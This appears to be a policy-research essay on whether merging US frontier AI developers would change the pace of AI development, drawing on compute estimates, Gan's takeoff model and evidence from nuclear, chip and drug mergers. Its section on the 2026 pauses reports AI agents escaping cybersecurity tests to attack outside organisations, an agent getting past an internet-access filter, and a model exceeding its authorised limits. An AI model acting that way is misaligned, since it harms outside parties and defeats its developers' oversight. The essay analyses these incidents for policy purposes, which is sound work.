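In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added that "no individual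 actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

These people know how their companies make decisions, and many of them work for competitors, so their agreement deserves some weight. But they describe pressure between countries as well as between companies, and a merger inside one bloc would remove only the pressure between that bloc's companies. They also do not estimate how much any company would slow down without its rivals.

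In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pace of improvement must slow because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside targets in July. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if that time is spent on safety. He also thinks commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom".

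Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on speed agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, which need not slow it down. Amodei wants the speed limits in the second step to bind other companies too. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express says that step would require an exemption from antitrust law. This difference fits the claim that companies find it hard to slow down alone.

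Amodei also gives reasons for speed unrelated to commercial rivalry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. A merged American project would still have both reasons to hurry. Competition is also not his only explanation for why companies did not slow down earlier. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

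Critics suspect that the call for a slowdown is self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed down together, the leader could keep its position.

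The critics' argument assumes that rivalry matters, even if they are right about the motive, because a company that does not fear its competitors gains little from limits on them. Their argument does make companies' own accounts of how much they would slow down without rivals less reliable. Private investors could also still press for growth after a merger. A single licensed developer would still have shareholders, though it could no longer lose customers to another frontier company.

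### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work despite the competition. Each had found that its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked outside organisations.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

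Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly set up tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

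OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

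On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

Rivals gained little that can be traced to the first pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on its index, Astra second, and Meta third among the companies. Astra scored four points higher than OpenAI's previous model. Nobody knows whether it would have come out earlier or scored higher without the pause. Anthropic had also been pausing some of its own training.

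The second pause and the shelved release came at a worse time for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led the same index with 58 points, compared with the 53 Astra had scored earlier in September. OpenAI announced the second pause only after Opus 5.5 was out, so the pause cannot explain Anthropic's lead. But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI without a new model it had planned to release, just after a rival had moved ahead.

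The pauses therefore show that competition does not make every delay impossible, but they are weaker evidence about longer delays. Two weeks is under a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stayed on top, and much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. If a head start is worth as much as it is in Gan's model, a two-week delay lowers a developer's odds of beating a given rival by less than 4 per cent, which a company in a serious race could accept.

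Both companies also stopped after accidents that threatened them directly. An agent that escapes from a test can damage its developer's own systems, bring in investigators and drive away customers. Even a company that ignored every danger to outsiders would have reason to stop until it had fixed such a problem. Anthropic originally promised to pause as soon as its precautions fell behind, even if no accident had happened. Competition probably discourages that kind of pause more, because it slows a company down without solving an immediate problem for the company itself.

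OpenAI's September decisions are the strongest evidence against an all-out race, since OpenAI gave up a major release while it was behind on at least one index. However, a model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to businesses, and OpenAI was already under federal investigation. A merged project would face less competition, which might make it easier to wait, but it would also face less pressure from unhappy customers, which is one of the commercial reasons for stopping.

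### Competing to look safe

Rivalry may also push companies to improve safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", so that companies improve their precautions to avoid looking worse than their rivals. If this works, removing rivals harms safety in a way that most of the models leave out.

OpenAI's response to Amodei's essay is what one would expect if AI companies compete to look safe. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. By the next day, Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. No law required OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, to match the commitment.

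OpenAI had other reasons to agree, though. It needed to restore trust after the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had already investigated OpenAI's agents and published the findings in August. The pledge also demanded less of OpenAI than a delay would have. Altman agreed that the industry should set a slower pace, but did not commit OpenAI to one. Elon Musk of xAI replied only that "Dario is right", without promising to admit evaluators. The episode therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that companies copy each other's safety measures when those measures are easy to see and don't affect their speed. Anthropic's policy contains much the same limit, as the company promises to try to match a competitor's better precaution but not necessarily to delay.

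Anthropic's pledge also fits a more cynical explanation. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) treats it as a way of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts a burden and asks governments to impose it on everyone, which gives Anthropic an advantage if others find the burden harder to bear. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar case and argues that strict rules would hurt new companies most. This could explain why Anthropic wants a legal requirement, but it explains less well why OpenAI, its largest competitor, volunteered before any government had acted. Perhaps both companies expected to gain an advantage over smaller ones.

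Promises of this kind can also improve a company's publicity more than its safety. According to the same American Conservative article, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would depend on Anthropic for a large contract and might be reluctant to report anything that would embarrass it. The public could not easily tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, so companies competing on reputation would have little reason to choose the strict one. A merger would end this competition and its benefits. The government would then have to set the standard itself, without a second American developer's precautions for comparison.

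### Nuclear plants after deregulation

The evidence from AI companies does not include a measurement of how competition affects safety. The US nuclear industry provides one, because competition reached some reactors and not others. For decades, local utilities ran the reactors and sold electricity at prices set by regulators. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Ownership also became more concentrated as a few companies bought many of the reactors, and the three largest eventually controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity.

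Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used 40 years of monthly data to compare nuclear reactors that were sold, before and after the sale, with reactors that remained under price regulation. This comparison removes the effect of changes across the whole industry, such as better equipment. They found that deregulation and consolidation together raised operating performance by about 10 per cent, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down for refuelling and repairs. They valued the extra electricity at roughly $2.5 billion a year.

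Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not get worse after the reactors were sold, and that it improved on some measures. She made the same kind of before-and-after comparison for safety records, including unplanned shutdowns, fires, penalties from the safety regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. The concern was that the new owners had saved time by neglecting safety, since an independent owner lost revenue every day that its reactor stood idle, whereas a utility under price regulation could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers.

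One likely reason is that a badly maintained reactor breaks down more often, so an owner that wants to sell more electricity also wants to prevent faults. Something similar happened at OpenAI, which lost training time and a product launch because of unsafe agents. Stronger commercial pressure therefore need not reduce every kind of safety, and can even improve the kind that keeps a business running.

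The comparison has serious limits. Reactor owners compete to sell electricity and win no special prize for being first, so the contest that drives most of the racing in Gan's model is missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licensed and inspected every reactor, whoever owned it, and could order a shutdown, while frontier developers have no comparable regulator. Minor faults and fines are also weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters. A company might prevent the faults that interrupt its work and still accept too much risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm others.

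The reactor sales also differ from a merged AI project in that the new owners still had to compete, even though ownership became more concentrated. A merged project would have no rival inside its bloc. Davis and Wolfram found that the new owners got more electricity out of the same reactors. A merged project might likewise get more training out of the same chips, unless the reactors improved mainly because their owners had to compete.

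## How much faster pooled computing power could make development

A merged project could gain compute in two ways. Its government could pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought, and the merger would bring the companies' existing chips under one management. A government can do either without the other, by subsidising separate companies or by merging them without paying for chips.

### An Apollo-sized budget

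Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, combined both effects to estimate, for Epoch AI, the largest training run a US national project could carry out. Their imagined project would take over most private AI compute and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Today that would be about $122 billion a year to match the Manhattan Project and $244 billion to match Apollo.

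They calculated the size of the run in two ways:

- Starting from the money, they assumed $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth of it going on things other than hardware. The chips this would buy could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 floating-point operations in a 100-day training run.
- Starting from the chips, they extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumed that the project took over most of them. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia processor that Epoch uses as its unit of compute, and about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

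Berg and Ho estimated that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run up to mid-2025. On the existing trend, runs of roughly this size would come around 2030.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of that size normally take about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government have its own orders filled first. Berg and Ho therefore expected chips to run short before electricity did.

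They also estimated that consolidation alone, without new money or faster construction, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. They put the gain from the whole programme at about two years, so pooling accounted for roughly half of it.

The estimate assumes money and political support. It leaves out the rise in chip prices that the government's own buying would cause, and a war over Taiwan could cut off much of the chip supply. Finishing by the end of 2027 also depends on an early start. The US government had begun no such project by December 2026, so it would now have to do most of the work in a year.

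### What public money would add now

Private spending has since overtaken this budget. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies therefore expect to spend in one year about as much as Berg and Ho's larger budget, which is $732 billion for three years at the Apollo rate. Even if a quarter of their spending had nothing to do with AI, the rest would be more than twice the Apollo rate.

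A single company may soon have as many chips as the imagined project. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after roughly quadrupling its compute in each of the previous two years. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 28 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre power, which also exceeds the project's 7.4. The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's position, because OpenAI spreads its chips over many sites and uses a large part of them to serve customers, whereas Berg and Ho assume the project uses all of its chips for one training run.

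Extra money also buys less when suppliers cannot keep up. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent. A government that entered this market would push prices up further and take many of its chips from other buyers. Its project would still speed up, but mostly by acquiring compute that already existed or was on order, so the effect would be closer to pooling than to new investment.

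Public money could matter more if one developer received all of it. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so an Apollo-sized budget would give a single project nearly five times that amount. Aschenbrenner's proposal for trillions of dollars would provide even more, as long as chipmakers could expand fast enough to use the money.

A government could also step in if private funding ran out. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports unprecedented borrowing and growing impatience among investors, whose selling cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500 billion in one day in October. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If lenders refused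 to cover that shortfall, public money would sustain a pace of development that the market would no longer pay for. Lenders have not refused so far, and Amazon and Alphabet have kept their plans for 2026 unchanged. For now, an Apollo-scale subsidy would probably add little to the industry's total compute, and a merged project would get most of its extra speed from pooling.

### How the companies divide their chips

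The gain from pooling depends on how much larger the combined stock of computing power is than the biggest company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
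|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone and somewhat less than the four to five times that Berg and Ho estimated. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute every year, it would reach the combined figure in about 11 months.

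Pooling brings this gain only once. After the merger, the project's compute could grow only as fast as it obtained new chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world total partly because they have taken a larger share of it. As that share rises, they will have less room to increase it further, whether or not they merge.

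A government could also take chips that frontier developers don't use. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the same five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran cloud services, smaller companies' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total. That is about eight times what OpenAI used. Requisitioning all of their compute would add more than merging the AI companies, but it is hard to imagine outside a war because it would shut down services that many businesses depend on.

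Even in an ordinary merger, the merged project would have to take over contracts with cloud providers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Anthropic alone has deals worth roughly $800 billion, most of which it cannot easily cancel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also uses four families of chips, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Code written for one family often needs rewriting for another, and the data centres are far apart, so the pooled chips would probably be less useful for one giant training run than their number suggests. They could still run many separate experiments.

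China has less computing power to pool. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese owners share the other 29 per cent with SpaceXAI, smaller American cloud companies and the rest of the world. However, Chinese developers can use more than China owns. US export rules stop direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them use such chips remotely, as LaC News24 points out. Trade records are also consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips having been smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

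### Training, experiments and customers

Companies use some of this compute to serve customers rather than to make better models. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27 per cent going to serving customers and at least 66 per cent to training, research and its own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware calculated these percentages from the filing for Anthropic's planned initial public offering.

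Most research compute goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that a company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training of released models made up 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, compared with 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's training compute. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in about a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

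A merged project could therefore increase its largest training run by much more than a factor of 3.5. If it raised the final run from a tenth of its research compute to half, that run would grow another fivefold, but the project would have to give up many of the experiments that show researchers how to train a model of that size. So the size of the largest run, which is what Berg and Ho estimate, can grow sharply without progress speeding up as much.

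### Three developers with one stock of chips

Gan's equation for the takeoff period can show how pooling would change the rate of progress. Gan does not study pooling, so the figures that follow are new calculations from his equation and baseline inputs.

In the model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. The total amount of research needed to finish the takeoff is fixed. If *m* equal developers pool their chips and put *x* per cent of them into research, the merged project has *m* times as much research compute at every moment as one developer using the same share. The takeoff period *T*, in months, then satisfies

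2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/(*mx*)).

With one developer and a research share of 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 2.83 and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Pooling three developers' chips at the same share reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1.83/1.73, or about 2.06, and shortens the takeoff to 12.5 months.

| Merged project's research share | Takeoff period (months) | Change from 18 months |
|---|---|---|
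| 95% | 9.8 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 12.5 | −5.5 |
| 25% | 15.8 | −2.2 |
| 16.7% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 25.4 | +7.4 |

Tripling the chips shortens the takeoff by less than a third if the share stays the same. One reason is that pace rises with the square root of compute, so three times the compute gives only 1.7 times the pace. Another is that compute in the model grows so quickly that each company triples its own stock in nine and a half months without merging.

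The effect is similar in a faster race. Three separate developers that each put 95 per cent of their compute into research, the most the model allows, take 14.6 months. Pooling cuts this to 9.8 months.

The merged project is slower than its members were only if the share of its chips it uses for research is less than a third of theirs. If three developers each used 50 per cent of their chips for research, a merged project with three times the chips of each matches their individual speed at 16.7 per cent. If it halves the share from 50 to 25 per cent, it still finishes about two months sooner than they would have.

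The five American developers together have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. If they merged, their project would be slower than OpenAI only if the share of compute it used for research was less than about 28 per cent of OpenAI's share. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so the merged project would have to use less than about 14 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic both use far more than that. If the merged project kept the share at 50 per cent, it would shorten an 18-month takeoff to 11.8 months.

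Hadshar and Davidson note in Forethought's analysis that a faster project need not finish early, because it could use its lead to slow down later. In the example with three developers, the project could pause for the 5.5 months it saved at the most dangerous stage, and the takeoff would still end after 18 months.

### Whether chips or incentives set the pace

Whether pooling speeds up development depends on why developers were not going faster already. In Gan's model, a developer weighs how much another month of delay would reduce the danger against its own reasons to hurry. That reduction depends on how fast capabilities advance, because safety knowledge builds up over time at the same rate however many chips the developer has. If its reasons to hurry stay the same, the developer therefore prefers the same takeoff period whether it has one company's chips or three. If it preferred 18 months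 before pooling, it will cut its research share to 16.7 per cent afterwards and still take 18 months. If losing rivals also gives it less reason to hurry, it will cut the share further and take longer.

Pooling leaves the speed of development unchanged only if the developer could already have gone faster. A developer that already uses 95 per cent of its compute for research may want to move faster than its chips allow. More chips would then shorten the takeoff, unless the developer's reasons to hurry weakened enough at the same time. The effect of pooling in this part of the model can be large, even though the same equation applies in both cases.

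Anthropic's accounts suggest that chips are scarce, and the company would surely use more if it had them. It says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute," and it pays extra to get chips at short notice. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

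But a developer that is short of chips still chooses how many to use for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from models that cost it $2.4 billion to run for customers. It could have sold more, but it used at least two-thirds of its compute for things other than serving customers. Some of that was ordinary internal work with Claude, but Anthropic clearly gave up present revenue to build better models. It could have chosen a lower research share, so its pace depended on its incentives as well as its supply of chips.

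Rivalry seems to be one of those incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless its models learn to improve their own successors, and that it will not slow down alone. A company selling shares has reason to stress its ambition, but it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors. If Anthropic means what it told them, a merger would remove one of its main reasons for devoting so many of its chips to research, and the merged project might use many of them to serve paying customers instead.

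Other companies' decisions about how to use their compute also point to incentives. SpaceXAI rented out a large data centre to a direct competitor, which it is unlikely to have done if a lack of chips were all that held back its own models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks further training would have taken more time as well as more compute, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was not due to a lack of chips either.

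Frontier developers want more chips than they can get, but none of the figures show a company devoting as large a share of its computing power to research as it could. The effect of a merger depends on the share that the merged project would choose, and companies' current choices are an imperfect guide to that because they make them while they have rivals. Under Aschenbrenner's plan to use every available chip, pooling would speed up development almost by definition. A project ordered to wait could instead reduce its research share and sell the spare capacity, which current demand suggests would be profitable.

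The model also leaves out a possible safety benefit of pooling. A merged project would have more chips for safety research too, and if these made safety knowledge grow faster, the same takeoff period would be less dangerous. Faster development would probably cancel some of that benefit. In Gan's model of a race between three developers, they speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and lose 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

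### Diminishing returns to compute

Gan assumes the square root rather than estimating it from data. If returns to compute diminish more steeply, pooling matters less. The equation gives the size of this reduction if one developer's takeoff at a 50 per cent research share is kept at 18 months.

| Effect of four times the research compute | Takeoff after three equal developers pool (months) |
|---|---|
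| Research runs 1.4 times as fast | 14.5 |
| Research runs twice as fast (Gan's assumption) | 12.5 |
| Research runs four times as fast | 10.4 |

Pooling shortens the takeoff in all three cases, but the size of the gain is uncertain by several months. The one-third condition does not change, because it only compares how much compute goes into research before and after the merger.

The real gain could be smaller than any of these if researchers have to do some steps one after another. Before a very large training run, they test their methods on a series of smaller ones, and each test has to finish before they know what to try next. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer and needed much more human effort than expected. A project that increased the size of its runs a thousandfold in two years would have to fit many such steps into that time, and extra chips would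 not speed up all of them.

Comparisons between companies also suggest that compute only partly explains which one leads. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, and Meta had a little more than half. Anthropic stayed close behind OpenAI in the first half of 2026 and was ahead on one index by September, while Meta remained behind both. Anthropic's compute deficit had probably shrunk because it was buying compute quickly in 2026, but the ranking still does not closely follow the amount of compute each company had.

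These observations come from a time when people still do much of the research. Gan's takeoff period starts only once AI can do the engineering, and skilled staff would then be less scarce. Chips might limit progress more than they do now, because developers would need them both to test ideas and to run the AIs doing the research. In that case, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 would understate how much a merged project could gain from pooling computing power at the stage when speed is most dangerous.

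## Pooled researchers and methods: less duplication, less variety

A merger would combine the companies' researchers and trade secrets as well as their chips. Today each frontier developer has to discover for itself much of what its rivals already know, such as which training methods fail at large scale. In a merged project, one team could run an experiment and share the result with the others. But researchers who share a plan and a manager tend to try fewer approaches, and if the manager chooses the wrong method, there is no domestic competitor to reveal the mistake.

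Suppose five companies each have a 20 per cent chance of finding an important new training method this year. If they all try the same approach, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance that anybody succeeds is still 20 per cent, and four of the five efforts add nothing. A merged project could give those four teams other work. If the companies try five independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. A merged project that kept only one of the five would have only a 20 per cent chance, although it could keep all five.

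### When sharing raises research effort

The standard economic model of joint research comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In the model, two companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. A company's research lowers its own production costs and also lowers its rival's costs by a fraction β of that saving. β is 0 if all findings stay secret and 1 if the rival benefits as much as the company that did the research.

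If company *i* does research *x*ᵢ and its rival does *x*ⱼ, each unit costs company *i* *A* − *x*ᵢ − β*x*ⱼ to make. Its profit before research costs is then

[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*ᵢ + (2β − 1)*x*ⱼ]² / 9*b*,

where *a* and *b* describe customers' demand. The last term in the brackets is the effect of the rival's research on company *i*. Leaked findings make company *i* cheaper, but the rival becomes cheaper too and takes some of its customers. The harm is larger when β is below 0.5, and the benefit is larger when β is above it. Separate companies ignore this effect on each other, whereas companies that plan research together take it into account. They therefore do less research than separate companies when β is below 0.5 and more when it is above.

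That threshold applies to companies that still compete for customers, as they would if a central project did only the pre-training. The threshold for a full merger is 0.41, according to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) in a correction published under the same title. It is lower because a company without competitors keeps more of the gain from its research. The table applies their formulas to one example, with *b*γ = 2, where γ sets the cost of research.

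| Fraction of findings that leaks (β) | Change in research: joint research, separate sales | Change in research: full merger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −56% | −50% |
| 0.2 | −40% | −30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | +17% |
| 0.8 | +78% | +116% |

These figures assume that the merger does not improve the flow of findings between the two laboratories. According to the correction, fully integrated laboratories would have a β of 1. If a merger achieved that, the formulas imply that research would increase regardless of earlier leakage. In the same example, two companies that had kept everything secret would do 75 per cent more research after such a merger. How well the merged teams communicate can therefore matter more than either threshold.

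AI is probably above both thresholds for basic ideas. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI then built ChatGPT on it. The 1990 correction also suggests that general research leaks more than applied development, so β may be much lower for engineering details such as how to keep a very large training run stable. Rivals catch up with each other's test scores within weeks, but this does not measure leakage because they could be discovering the same things independently.

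When leakage is high, the model predicts that merging AI developers would increase research, because separate companies do less of it when rivals can copy the results. But frontier developers show little sign of this restraint and already spend billions of dollars a year on research. The model also leaves out any prize for being first, which is the main reason developers hurry in Gan's race model. It therefore gives a real reason that a merger could speed up development, but cannot show that this effect outweighs the slowing effect of losing rivals.

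### Why twice the staff means less than twice the progress

In the same model, doubling the result of research costs four times as much, so doubling the budget gives only 1.41 times the result. Gan makes the same assumption about compute. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin do not estimate this relationship from data, but there are good reasons to expect something similar for staff. A laboratory tries its most promising ideas first, so additional researchers work on less promising ones. Some have to wait for others' results, and larger groups spend more time coordinating. In AI, additional researchers also compete for the same chips unless compute grows with the staff.

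This affects how a merged project should organise its researchers. Suppose two equal laboratories would each make one unit of progress alone, and their combined budget stays the same after they merge.

- As separate companies, each has its own unit plus whatever leaks from the other, or 1 + β.
- If the merged project keeps both laboratories and they share everything, it has 2 units.
- If it puts everyone in one laboratory working on one programme, it has 1.41 units.

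When only a fifth of findings leak, each separate company has 1.2 units, so both kinds of merger speed up progress. When four-fifths leak, each already has 1.8. Sharing the rest adds 11 per cent, but a single laboratory would be about 21 per cent slower than the separate companies. Merging therefore helps most when companies keep the most secrets, but a merged project can lose that gain by making everyone work on the same thing. The calculation assumes that the two laboratories never make the same discovery. The more often they do, the less progress is lost by combining them.

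### Chip makers and drug companies

Fourteen American chip manufacturers that were losing ground to Japan formed a joint research organisation called SEMATECH in 1987. The Defense Department paid almost half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Member companies lent it more than half of its 400 technical staff, but the companies remained competitors and did most of their research themselves.

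*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compares changes in research spending at members and non-members of Sematech, the US chip consortium, using data on 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. The data included only six of the members. The paper estimates that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales, or $300 million a year in total. Irwin and Klenow interpret this as less duplication, with members getting the same knowledge for less money. But their productivity figures varied too much to show whether members learned as much as before, and they did not measure how quickly chips improved.

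The $300 million estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of the published results and found substantial errors in them. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Their results still suggest that members spent somewhat less, but the margins of error are too large to support the $300 million figure.

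Lower spending does not have to mean slower progress. If five AI developers repeat the same experiment and a merged project runs it once, the merger frees four-fifths of the cost. A project under orders to hurry would spend that money on more experiments. Flamm and Wang also explain how sharing can increase total research. Two companies may each find a project too expensive because of the preliminary work it requires, but if they split that work, both projects may become worthwhile. SEMATECH adopted a plan in 1992 to shorten the time between generations of chip technology, so its members evidently saw shared research as more than a way to save money.

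SEMATECH also shows the danger of a common plan. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving cash to equipment suppliers. They could leave after two years' notice and continue their own research, but a team that disagreed with the managers of a merged AI project would have no independent laboratory to return to.

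Drug companies provide evidence on full mergers. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merging European drug companies and their rivals with similar companies that no merger had affected. Within four years, patenting fell by more than 40 per cent at the merged companies and by 25 per cent at their rivals, according to a review of the field, *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023). Research spending also fell. The study did not measure how long a new drug took to develop.

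Fewer patents could partly mean less duplication, because a merged company need not patent two versions of the same idea. But patents also fell at rivals, whose laboratories had not merged, so weaker competition is a more likely reason. The declines were concentrated in research-intensive markets and in technologies where the companies' work overlapped, and frontier AI developers fit both descriptions. However, a drug company may lose interest in research because new products would replace profitable old ones. A government project with orders to reach AGI would not have that reason to slow down, so the finding applies better to a single licensed company that sells AI for profit.

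Other studies give mixed results. Haucap and Stiebale report that most evaluations of mergers between direct competitors find less innovation, including one by Ornaghi in which drug companies' patenting fell by more than 25 per cent and research spending by about 6 per cent. But Bena and Li found that mergers across many industries increased innovation, especially where the companies' technologies overlapped. Bennato and colleagues found that innovation rose on some measures after mergers reduced the number of hard-disk manufacturers from five to three. In the same industry, Igami and Uetake estimated that incentives to innovate rise steeply with the first few competitors and then level off. If AI is similar, removing one of five developers would weaken those incentives much less than removing the last rival.

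None of these results directly measures the variety of research, and Haucap and Stiebale knew of no evaluation of how mergers affect its novelty. *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) offers a hint. It found more innovation in labelling and manufacturing after drug mergers, but no increase in new drug approvals. Competition does not guarantee variety either. Bryan and colleagues, whom the review also cites, argue that it pushes companies towards quick but less promising projects, and found evidence of this in drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic. A merged AI project without a close rival could pursue slower and more original work, if its managers wanted to.

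### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

The closest case in AI is Google's April 2023 merger of its Brain team with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. According to The Next Web, the two had developed a rivalry even though they already belonged to the same parent company. This supports Forethought's warning that teams inside a merged project might still race each other.

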